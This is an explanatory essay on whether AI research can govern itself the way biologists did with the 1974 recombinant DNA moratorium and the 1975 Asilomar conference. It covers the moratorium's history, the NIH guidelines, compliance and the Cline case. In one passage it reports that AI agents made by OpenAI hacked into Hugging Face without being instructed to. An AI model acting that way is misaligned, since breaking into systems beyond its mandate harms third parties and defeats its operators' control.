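# Scientific self-governance in biology and in commercially driven AI research

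## What is the argument that biology could restrain itself and AI cannot?

Scientific self-governance means that the members of a research field decide which work is acceptable and enforce those decisions through means the field controls, such as reputation, publication and peer-reviewed funding. The standard example comes from molecular biology, where in 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain genetic experiments until the field could judge the danger, and the colleagues complied. Writers on artificial intelligence have often cited this episode since 2023. Some want AI researchers to copy it, while others think they cannot because AI research lacks something the biologists had.

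The experiments concerned recombinant DNA, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. Cobb (2025) recalls in *Money and murder* that researchers hoped to make drugs such as insulin with engineered bacteria, and that they were terrified of accidentally creating diseases. Biologists agreed to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on a limited class of these experiments. It lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced it with safety guidelines.

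The other biological case is germline editing, or changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations can inherit the change. Biologists do this mainly with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool nicknamed "DNA scissors", according to Caltech Magazine's *Threading the Needle*. So far they have largely held back from clinical use, which means starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Frontier AI, a looser term, covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. The institute had the biologists in mind, and Blue and Hogan (2024) trace how it followed the Asilomar pattern of an invitation-only conference, a set of principles and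 then a call for a pause. In September 2026 a similar call came from the heads of AI companies. Ruwitch (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a global slowdown and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work had agreed with him online.

### The four premises

Few people who make the argument set it out in full. Put together from its various tellings, it runs like this:

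1. Biologists did restrain themselves. They put off work that they could do and wanted to do.
2. The restraint depended on scientists governing their own field.
3. Self-governance of that kind needs certain conditions: leaders whom the field recognises, funders whom most researchers share, careers built on publication, and weak commercial stakes.
4. Frontier AI research does not meet those conditions.

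The usual source for the claim that biologists restrained themselves is Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group behind the 1974 call for a moratorium and later won a Nobel Prize. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked its terms and the way his group had announced it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account and adds that no field of science had held a voluntary moratorium before.

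The argument that biology could restrain itself draws partly on how people remember Asilomar. An abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted describes the meeting's legacy as more an approach than a set of rules, a "near-mythic" precedent in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves. But the argument depends on what actually happened, which may differ from how it is remembered.

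The conditions come mostly from what the biologists of the 1970s happened to have. The fullest list is in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who said the signatories of the 1974 letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Three of the conference's five organisers later won Nobel Prizes. One public agency, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded most of the research. Commercial involvement was limited. The drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar because of its insulin business, but Berg told Grace that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique.

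### What the three tools withhold

A scientist who ignores a purely professional rule commits no crime. The field enforces such rules by withholding things the scientist needs from other people, which it can do in three main ways.

A public statement, such as an open letter or a conference declaration, puts the reputation of anyone who defies it at risk. Everyone in the field learns what is off limits and that everyone else knows it too, so nobody who goes ahead can plead ignorance. Colleagues can then stop inviting, recommending or working with the offender. This needs no office or budget, but it does need signatories whose good opinion matters to other researchers, because a letter from people at the edge of a field is easy to ignore.

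Journal norms are shared editorial practices of refusing or restricting papers that break a field's ethical or safety rules. A researcher whose paper is refused loses the publication and the credit for finding something first. Editors see the work only after it is done, so the norms work by discouraging experiments that no respectable journal will print. This deters someone who wants a paper much more than someone who wants a product or simply wants to know the answer. Editors can also hold back results that would help others do harm. David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that journal editors decided which influenza virus research was too dangerous to publish.

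A funder rule is a condition that a researcher must meet to receive or keep a grant. The funder can enforce it by withholding money, even before an experiment starts. Its reach depends on how many researchers rely on the same funder. Baltimore recalled, according to Grace, that NIH supplied more than 90% of research money at the time, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its rules. A biologist who disliked the conditions had few other places to apply. Because NIH is a government agency that distributes public money, this kind of funding counts as self-governance only to the extent that scientists write the rules and judge the applications.

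An academic's publications, funding and reputation are hard to separate. Papers win grants, grants pay for the work behind the next papers, and both build the reputation that brings students and jobs, so losing one endangers the others. By contrast, a company researcher's employer pays the salary, owns the computers and turns the results into a product. That researcher may still care a good deal about colleagues' opinion, but the field has much less to withhold. This difference is central to the claim that AI lacks biology's mechanism for restraining itself.

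These tools can also be used against caution. Grace recounts how Andrew Lewis, an NIH scientist, hesitated to share some potentially dangerous hybrid viruses with other laboratories. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, threatened to write to the director of NIH, to the journal *Science* and to Congress until Lewis gave them up. Watson was using standing and public money as leverage to get the viruses shared.

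### Who has drawn the contrast

The idea that Asilomar could not happen again predates the current debate about AI. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees wrote, in a passage Grace quotes, that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in the 1970s because the research community had grown and commercial pressure had made it more competitive.

Berg came to a similar view a year later, while discussing stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. In the 1970s, he argued, the warning had come from the people doing the research, it concerned public health, and the scientists had settled the matter before a fixed opposition could form. They also all wanted a settlement, because they wanted the science to go on and did not want outsiders to write its rules. The newer controversies were "often beset with economic self-interest". People who apply Berg to AI, which he does not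 mention, tend to stop at that phrase. But in the same sentence he goes on to name ethical and religious conflicts that he thought nearly irreconcilable, and he relies mainly on these to explain why another Asilomar would fail. He also includes germline gene therapy among the issues he thought such a meeting could not resolve, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that treats gene-edited embryos as biology's second success.

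Berg went further on commerce in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. Grace quotes its closing advice that scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* paraphrases another passage, in which Berg observed that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could meet and speak their minds. The article immediately adds its own comparison, that most AI scientists work for private companies, which a quick reader could mistake for Berg's opinion. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* repeats the contrast in very similar words, so the two articles are better counted as one source.

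Other writers have made the comparison too. Rogers (2023), who reported from Asilomar as a journalist, noted in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, an essay first printed in the Los Angeles Times, that much AI research goes on in hundreds of companies, "none as easily regulated as academic institutions". He expected politicians to write the rules this time. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026), published after the industry leaders' appeal of September 2026, contrasts the US National Academy of Sciences and the scientists who spoke at Asilomar, who knew the technology, with the very rich business owners now warning about AI techniques that only their own companies know and control.

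The nearest thing to a complete statement comes from the lawyer Rahul Matthan, in Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. His main example is neither of the two biological cases above but mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems and antibiotics might have no grip on such organisms. In December 2024 a group of scientists urged in *Science* that nobody create them, and the lead author, Kate Adamala, had herself been a principal investigator on a large grant for mirror-cell research. Matthan gives five reasons why that restraint has held so far:

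- researchers in the field shared the view that nobody could contain the harm;
- investors had put no money into the dangerous line of work;
- so few people were involved that they could reach an agreement;
- no government was counting on winning a race to build such organisms;
- the leading figures proved willing to drop their own projects.

He writes that AI "fails on every one". His list overlaps with the third premise's conditions on commerce and, roughly, on leadership. He leaves out funders and journals and adds rivalry between states, which journals and grant committees could do little about.

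Grace studied a different question, whether efforts to prepare for advanced AI were hopelessly ambitious, so citing her study in support of either side stretches it. After a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she picked six features that made such efforts look unpromising and checked whether Asilomar had shared them. She found the two cases similar or hard to tell apart on three: how complex the risk was to predict, how narrowly useful the precautions were, and how little feedback people could get on whether they worked. Recombinant DNA was a novel danger, though probably less novel than AI. The cases differed more clearly in expert concern and timing. Eminent biologists led the effort in their own field, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. Asilomar dealt with experiments already under way, while AI safety work was mostly aimed at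 events at least fifteen years away.

Both of those differences have shrunk. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, were publicly urging caution. The appeal of September 2026 followed what Ruwitch describes as a string of incidents, including one in which AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without being instructed to. Grace discusses commercial involvement separately from the six features, as one of many things that participants and observers thought had mattered.

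### A weak conclusion and a strong one

If all four premises are true, a letter from eminent researchers, backed by editors and grant committees, would not stop a frontier developer, so nobody can restrain frontier AI by the route biology took. This is the weak conclusion, and it leaves open whether legislation, treaties, liability in court or a bargain among the companies could restrain it.

The strong conclusion is that nobody can restrain AI at all, so one party's caution adds no safety. This requires two further claims, that every other route to restraint also fails and that rivals will almost completely replace whatever a cautious party gives up. If one developer cancels a training run and a competitor finishes an equivalent model on the same date, the cautious developer has lost ground without making the world safer. If the competitor finishes six months later, the caution has delayed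 the model by six months, which may or may not be worth the lost ground. None of the four premises concerns the length of such a delay.

The argument for the strong conclusion usually describes a race. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, a report for NPR's Planet Money, treats the race as a collective action problem: "No one wants to slow down unless everyone does." Taken literally, the sentence describes competitors who would slow down if they could count on the others to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and a trustworthy agreement solves it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to slow down is unreliable without enforcement. The strong conclusion requires either a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can enforce an agreement or an assurance problem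 in which nobody can provide a trustworthy one. Planet Money, however, draws a hopeful lesson and presents Asilomar as a case in which scientists solved a problem of this type.

Others lean the opposite way. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) pointed out that private companies do most AI research and judged a six-month pause "unlikely to achieve much". The columnist gave the complete freeze demanded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about as much chance as the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The columnist also doubted biology's record, since hazardous biological research goes on in China and elsewhere. States are racing as well. Ruwitch reported that President Trump responded to the September 2026 appeal by saying that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted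 to keep it that way.

Although AI fails his five tests, Matthan draws only the weak conclusion. In Mint, he asks governments to build up their capacity to regulate, with evaluations of what models can do and transparency after their release. He allows that a moratorium like those in biology might still suit a few narrow areas, such as AI systems that help to design organisms on their own.

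## How did biologists pause and resume recombinant DNA research?

The pause grew out of one experiment at Stanford. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory planned to use SV40, a monkey virus known to cause tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. As a trial, the group would join the virus's DNA to genes that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses to process the sugar galactose. Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, was also interested in putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli* to see whether the bacterium would copy it.

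Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Berg was proposing to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into a bacterium that lives in people, and the virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells. Many people had already been exposed to SV40 because some lots of polio vaccine had contained it, but nobody had shown either that it harmed them or that it could not.

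Berg asked other scientists what they thought. On a visit to NIH, he told the virologist Andrew Lewis that some of them thought nobody should take this step until they knew more. That autumn he told his co-workers that they would postpone the transfer into *E. coli*. They continued with the rest of the project and made the hybrid molecule in 1972. This first act of restraint was a laboratory head's decision to postpone one step of a project after a colleague's phone call, and no committee or rule required it.

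He also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, met at Asilomar in January 1973, two years before the famous conference there. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, and they outlined precautions for laboratories. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson rejected this because the people who died might have had nothing to do with the research. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

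### A vote on the last morning

Berg's method of joining DNA was laborious. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that made the job much easier. EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular site and, as Mertz and Ronald Davis found at Stanford, leaves "sticky" ends that will pair with any other piece cut the same way. Within months Boyer and Stanley Cohen, also of Stanford, had used it on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosomes and sometimes pass to one another. They joined two plasmids with genes for resistance to different antibiotics and put the product into *E. coli*.

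Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer meeting in New England. Someone in the audience remarked that researchers could now combine any DNA. Later that day, two researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs scheduled a discussion for the final morning. After about half an hour, the remaining attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and agreed to publish the letter.

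In a draft of that letter, Singer and Söll (1973) called some of the new hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They proposed a committee to study the problem and recommend actions or guidelines "should that seem necessary". Nobody at the conference had asked anyone to stop an experiment, but *Science* printed the letter in September, and the Academy then had to respond to a public request.

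The Academy handed the matter to its new Assembly of Life Sciences. Singer suggested Berg as chairman, and Berg invited six others to a one-day meeting at MIT on 17 April 1974: David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group agreed to do so. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want their statement to look like a private letter among friends, so the group became an official committee of the Assembly. Fredrickson compared the drafts and found that the Academy's reviewers had replaced the signatories' air of self-sacrifice with a call for all scientists to join them.

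### What the Berg letter covered

The committee released its letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and *Science* published it on 26 July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Eleven people signed it, the seven who had met at MIT plus Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness. The four extra names came partly from bargaining. According to the writer John Lear, whose account Fredrickson follows, Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended the MIT meeting and feared that the committee would single out his field. He threatened to publish a rival letter and asked Boyer to join him. Berg then invited Cohen to endorse the committee's letter, and later added the other three.

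The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
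- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

Mertz's planned transfer of SV40 DNA into a bacterium belonged to Type 2. For a third group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or to bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), the committee asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" their plans. It was concerned because the DNA of many animal cells has sequences in common with certain tumour viruses. Such experiments were already under way with toad and fruit-fly DNA, including unpublished work by three of the signatories, Hogness, Davis and Boyer.

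The signatories also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting of scientists early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

### Did everybody stop?

The usual evidence that biologists observed the moratorium is weaker than its repetition suggests. In 2004 Berg called the moratorium "universally observed", in a sentence taken almost word for word from Berg and Singer (1995), *The recombinant DNA controversy*. The National Library of Medicine uses the same two words, but the three statements do not amount to three independent confirmations. As organisers of the Asilomar meeting, Berg and Singer were well placed to hear of a breach, but they also had an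 interest in the moratorium's reputation.

Fredrickson gives more specific evidence. In August 1974 Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to colleagues around the world. He thought the scope of the recommendations needed work, but he pledged to stop his ongoing Type 1 experiments and not to begin any Type 2 experiments. In France the state research agency applied a similar halt when it reviewed grants that summer, so French compliance was not purely voluntary. Even an opponent took the letter seriously. Ephraim Anderson, who studied bacterial plasmids at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, read a version in *Nature* that was missing a word and concluded that it banned his long-standing research. He immediately complained to the journal that the statement was pompous.

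However, nobody was checking compliance, and the committee had not arranged for anyone to register experiments or inspect laboratories. NIH had a smaller agreement with outside researchers in the same years. After Lewis pressed the point, it began requiring them to sign a memorandum of understanding before it sent them potentially hazardous viruses, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to honour it.

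Even so, the claim of general compliance is probably about right. Fredrickson is frank about the quarrels and mentions no breach, and a forbidden experiment would have been awkward to publish. The halt also lasted only seven months and covered only two kinds of construction. A meeting to reconsider it was already planned, and researchers could keep working on nearly everything else. General compliance supports the claim that biologists put off work they could do and wanted to do, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would have behaved if the halt had lasted ten years.

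### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Of these, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Attendance was by invitation, and most of the scientists were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments or were experts on some part of the hazard. Reporters could attend if they held their stories until the conference ended.

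Grace records that the organisers explicitly excluded from the agenda the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. Berg and Singer confirmed that they had deliberately left out the ethics of such applications, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications seemed remote. The session on ethical and legal concerns dealt with the laboratory work itself. This narrow agenda made agreement easier, because the participants had to settle only how to do certain experiments safely, which they knew something about, and not how the results should eventually be used.

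They found even the narrow question hard. Working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids and phages, on animal viruses, and on DNA from higher organisms. The plasmid group presented a long, cautious scheme that sorted experiments into many classes. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, warned that its recommendations might become legislation. Anderson asked the panel members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit that they had too little. The virus group's proposal was only two pages long. All but one of its members thought most experiments could go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute rules for tumour viruses. Lewis dissented in a minority report, asking scientists to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the group supported such carriers too.

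Watson had signed the letter seven months earlier, but on the second day he called for ending the moratorium without imposing the categorical restrictions that the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately stood up and asked him what had changed.

Sydney Brenner, of the Molecular Biology Laboratory in Cambridge, did the most to find a compromise. That afternoon he led a session on what was later called biological containment. Until then the discussion had mostly concerned physical containment, meaning the hoods, air locks and other barriers that keep an organism inside a room. Brenner proposed also weakening the organism so that it would die if it escaped. The idea was not entirely new, but both the people who feared an escape and those who wanted to resume work could accept it. Phage specialists stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer phage on paper.

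On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability, which strengthened the scientists' wish to settle the matter themselves. The organisers then worked through the night on a provisional statement. On the final morning Brenner asked for a show of hands on the proposition that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. After hours of argument over details, Berg called a vote on the whole statement, and four or five people voted against it.

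Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were among those who voted against the statement. Waclaw Szybalski, of the University of Wisconsin, and Philippe Kourilsky, of the Pasteur Institute, later said that they had also voted no. Cohen said he did so because he could not support a document without seeing its wording. His objection was reasonable, since the organisers redrafted the statement after the meeting and incorporated written comments that arrived later. The vote count also leaves out doubts among those who voted in favour. Anderson voted yes because he had not had time to think the issues through, and he kept criticising the meeting for years.

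Another group of critics thought the conference was too permissive. Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The signatories wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

### From a halt to a scale of precautions

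Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the final text in June 1975 as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its two principles were that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and match the level of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the risk estimates were largely guesswork, precautions should start strict and be relaxed as knowledge improved.

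The organisers described four levels of risk, each with its own kind of laboratory. At the minimal level, scientists followed the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory, which meant not eating or smoking and disinfecting promptly. At the highest, staff passed through air locks, changed their clothes, showered on the way out and worked with filtered or incinerated exhaust air. From the moderate level upwards, as well as physical barriers, scientists had to use a host bacterium and a vector (the plasmid or phage that carries the foreign DNA) that multiplied poorly outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits for the time being, namely cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

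Biologists delayed certain experiments for about seven months and then permitted most of them under conditions. The organisers had never proposed renouncing recombinant DNA research. The new rules were stricter than the moratorium on cloning mammalian DNA in bacteria. Biologists only had to think carefully before doing this in 1974, but from 1975 they needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector, which the organisers said only would become available in the near future.

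### The 1976 guidelines

On 7 October 1974, NIH set up the committee that the Berg letter had asked for, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). It first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent well over a year writing permanent rules. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists fourteen members as of July 1976. All were scientists or physicians except Emmette Redford, who came from a school of public affairs in Texas. Among the members, Hogness had signed the Berg letter, Curtiss had publicly pledged to follow it, and Szybalski had voted against the Asilomar statement.

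The committee debated three versions. In February 1976 a second group, which advised the NIH director and now included people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work, discussed the proposals at an open meeting. Fredrickson, as director, issued the guidelines on 23 June. A notice in the Federal Register, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. The treatment of antibiotic resistance is one example:

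| Experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding antibiotic resistance to bacteria | Deferred if the resistance was new to them | Allowed; for human pathogens, only with moderate- or high-risk containment | Barred if the microbe was not known to acquire the trait naturally and the change could compromise a useful drug |
| Cloning toxin genes | Deferred | Deferred | Barred for highly potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin |
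| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids or phages | Deferred | Mostly allowed, with moderate-risk containment | Barred for the more dangerous viruses |
| Cloning mammalian DNA in bacteria | "Carefully weighed" | Allowed, with moderate-risk containment and a weakened host and vector | Allowed, with physical and biological containment |

NIH also barred the deliberate release of any recombinant organism and experiments likely to make plant diseases more virulent or more widespread. It set physical and biological containment requirements for all other experiments. The physical levels ranged from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. The biological levels for *E. coli* ranged from EK1 to EK3. All three used K12, a laboratory strain descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s.

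K12 does not usually settle in the human bowel, but it can survive the journey through it and might transfer a plasmid to the bacteria that live there. EK1 systems combined K12 with vectors that were unlikely to spread this way. EK2 required further mutations in the strain, the vector or both, and laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside special conditions. For example, the bacterium might need a nutrient it could not get in nature, or die on contact with bile salts. EK3 systems were EK2 systems that had also passed tests in animals, including primates or people.

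Suppose a researcher with an NIH grant wanted to clone a mouse gene in *E. coli* in the autumn of 1976. If she could not isolate the gene first, she would cut up all of the mouse's DNA, attach the random fragments to plasmids, and then search for the bacterium with the right one. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment. It was a concern because Berg and colleagues thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Their Asilomar rule called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector. The nearest equivalents on NIH's 1976 scales were P3 for the laboratory and EK2 for the host and vector. NIH's rules were generally stricter, so she should probably have expected to need at least that combination.

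P3 containment required a room with restricted entry, kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air leaked in and not out. Researchers had to transfer cultures inside a safety cabinet, wear gloves when handling infectious material and put filters on the vacuum lines. Everyone working in the room needed training and an emergency plan. Some would have had to change their habits, because molecular biologists had been used to handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth.

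For experiments that required EK2, biologists could not use ordinary K12, or weaken a strain themselves and begin work. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 system after the RAC had examined the test data. By January 1977, according to Singer, he had approved one *E. coli* strain, for use with either of two plasmids, and one modified phage. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system. Shotgun experiments with mammalian DNA could therefore be delayed well beyond the seven months of the moratorium, even though it had ended.

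Under the Asilomar scheme, a researcher working with a fragment of mouse DNA could move it to less demanding conditions once she had fully characterised it. If she had started with purified DNA of known function and could judge it harmless, she could have used a low-risk laboratory and existing vectors from the beginning.

The guidelines still depended heavily on expert opinion. In the draft environmental impact statement published with NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), officials acknowledged that confidence in them rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience to go on. In 1974 eleven scientists had asked their colleagues to pause some experiments voluntarily, but from 23 June 1976 NIH, a federal agency, made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its funding. It also recommended that researchers describe their containment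 procedures when they published. NIH hoped that laboratories elsewhere would adopt the same rules, but the original version bound only the research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

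## Was it the scientists' own rules that held, or pressure from outside?

The answer depends on the period. Between July 1974 and February 1975, biologists had only a request to follow. Laboratories with federal support got an interim rule the day after Asilomar, and from June 1976 NIH made the full guidelines a condition of its funding. By then a city council was holding hearings on recombinant DNA, and Congress would soon take an interest. Researchers who complied in 1977 therefore had several reasons to do so that researchers in 1974 had lacked.

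### Seven months on a request

The moratorium is the closest thing to a test of what a scientists' statement can achieve alone. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues could "urge" others to join them, but they could not punish anyone who refused. For comparison, in the months before their letter, Berg's misgivings were no secret but had little influence even on the people around him. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of Berg's part in the controversy, scientists kept telephoning him to ask for the materials for joining DNA, with "some kind of horror experiment" in mind. When he asked whether they had thought about the hazards, he found that they had not. A student in his own laboratory secretly helped Boyer and Cohen clone frog DNA in bacteria.

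After the letter appeared, Baltimore put aside polio studies that would have used the new technique, and histories of the period report no forbidden experiments. The comparison with earlier private conversations is loose, since the letter did not ask people to stop cloning frog DNA, but it suggests that a public statement from eleven prominent scientists had an effect that those conversations had not. The signatories had also accepted the same limits themselves.

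Some critics think outside pressure was already influencing scientists in 1974, because the scientists expected the government to step in if they did nothing. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote Baltimore, without giving a source, telling a group at MIT that year that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would constrain researchers too much. Roger Dworkin, one of the lawyers who spoke at Asilomar, provides better evidence of the same motive in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). He recalled that the scientists ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order, while often repeating that it was crucial to avoid outside control.

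Baltimore's remark, if he made it, helps explain why scientists wanted a conference. It explains less well why biologists who had signed nothing put their experiments aside. Whatever the scientists feared from the government in 1974 had not happened yet. The main push for legislation came in 1977, and Fredrickson records that Baltimore, opening the Asilomar meeting, reminded the audience that if it could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

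### What the lawyers added

Fear of outsiders had a clearer effect on the rules that replaced the moratorium, and the organisers deliberately created some of that fear. Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer and the husband of Maxine Singer, chose the panel that spoke on the third evening. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting recalled in his essay *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that his job was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped from a laboratory and caused harm.

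Dworkin's talk covered personal injury lawsuits, workers' compensation and federal workplace safety law. He told the scientists that they might be liable if their work harmed anyone. He wrote that a legal audience would have found this elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He also suggested that if they wanted to avoid outside control, they should err on the side of regulating themselves too much. In passing, he raised the possibility that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over recombinant DNA. According to Fredrickson, that idea came up several more times that evening.

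The next day, several members of the drafting committee told Dworkin that the legal discussion had strongly influenced the statement. Dworkin's account may be unreliable, since he was describing his own influence and says the moratorium lasted two years, when it lasted seven months. But Berg also later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience".

But the lawyers did not create the guidelines. Baltimore had already announced on the first morning that the committee would present a statement for agreement on the last day, and the plasmid group had arrived with a proposal stricter than many participants liked. The threat of liability probably made participants more willing to agree and less inclined to argue for lax rules. The moratorium was nearly over by then, so the threat cannot explain it.

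### A rule that scientists wrote and the government enforced

The Asilomar statement had no legal standing abroad, and in the United States it was only advice to a federal agency. Dworkin compared the conference to a town meeting in colonial New England, where people who lived close together and had to get along would ratify whatever their leading citizens proposed. Having agreed in public, they felt morally bound. But a town meeting could also make law, and Dworkin considered the conference's lack of this power the basic failing of the whole approach.

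NIH made the advice enforceable by attaching it to grants. Whether the result still counts as self-governance depends on who decided what was acceptable and who controlled enforcement.

Scientists made most of the decisions. They had asked for the advisory committee, and they held all but one of its seats in 1976. Fredrickson says the plasmid group's report from Asilomar became the template for the committee's recommendations. The director who signed the guidelines was also a scientist, but he signed them as a federal official, after taking advice from a second group that included non-scientists, and he could have rejected the committee's draft.

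Enforcement depended on the government, because a committee of biologists could not cut off a colleague's grant on its own authority. Fredrickson explains that since 1945, federal agencies had awarded research money largely on the judgement of scientific peers. Researchers who had once worried that government funding would take away their freedom found that it did not, and came to think of their profession as largely self-regulating. But the money was public, and Congress or the health department could change the terms. NIH also had a conflict of interest that a separate regulator would not have had, because it was policing a field that it wanted to flourish.

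Delegated self-governance seems the most accurate name for the arrangement. Scientists wrote most of the rule, and the state supplied a sanction they could not have created by signing a letter. A field without a common public funder therefore lacks some government enforcement power as well as a professional custom.

Compliance with the funder's rule was good but not perfect. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper commissioned for a report on human cloning, discusses three awkward cases. In one, a San Francisco laboratory inadvertently breached the guidelines when it cloned the genes for rat insulin and growth hormone with a plasmid called pBR322. Its leaders did not mention the breach when they talked about their success in the spring of 1977. In another, Harvard researchers did recombinant DNA experiments before the university had a memorandum of agreement with NIH. The third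 case was the most serious.

### What Martin Cline lost

Martin Cline was chief of haematology and oncology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little of one component of haemoglobin. He planned to take bone marrow cells from a patient, add working copies of the gene for that component and put the cells back. The patient's children would not inherit any change, so this was not germline editing, but nobody was known to have tried genetic engineering on humans before.

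Cline asked UCLA for permission to carry out the procedure. In July 1980, while he was waiting for an answer, he performed it on two women, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's reviewers later turned him down. According to the federal health department's appeals board (*UCLA School of Medicine*, DAB No. 340, 1982), the Israeli committee that authorised the treatment had asked both UCLA and NIH whether the proposed research came under the NIH guidelines. Cline did not tell the Israeli doctors that he had used recombinant genes until he telephoned them after returning to the United States. They were concerned that he had not told them earlier.

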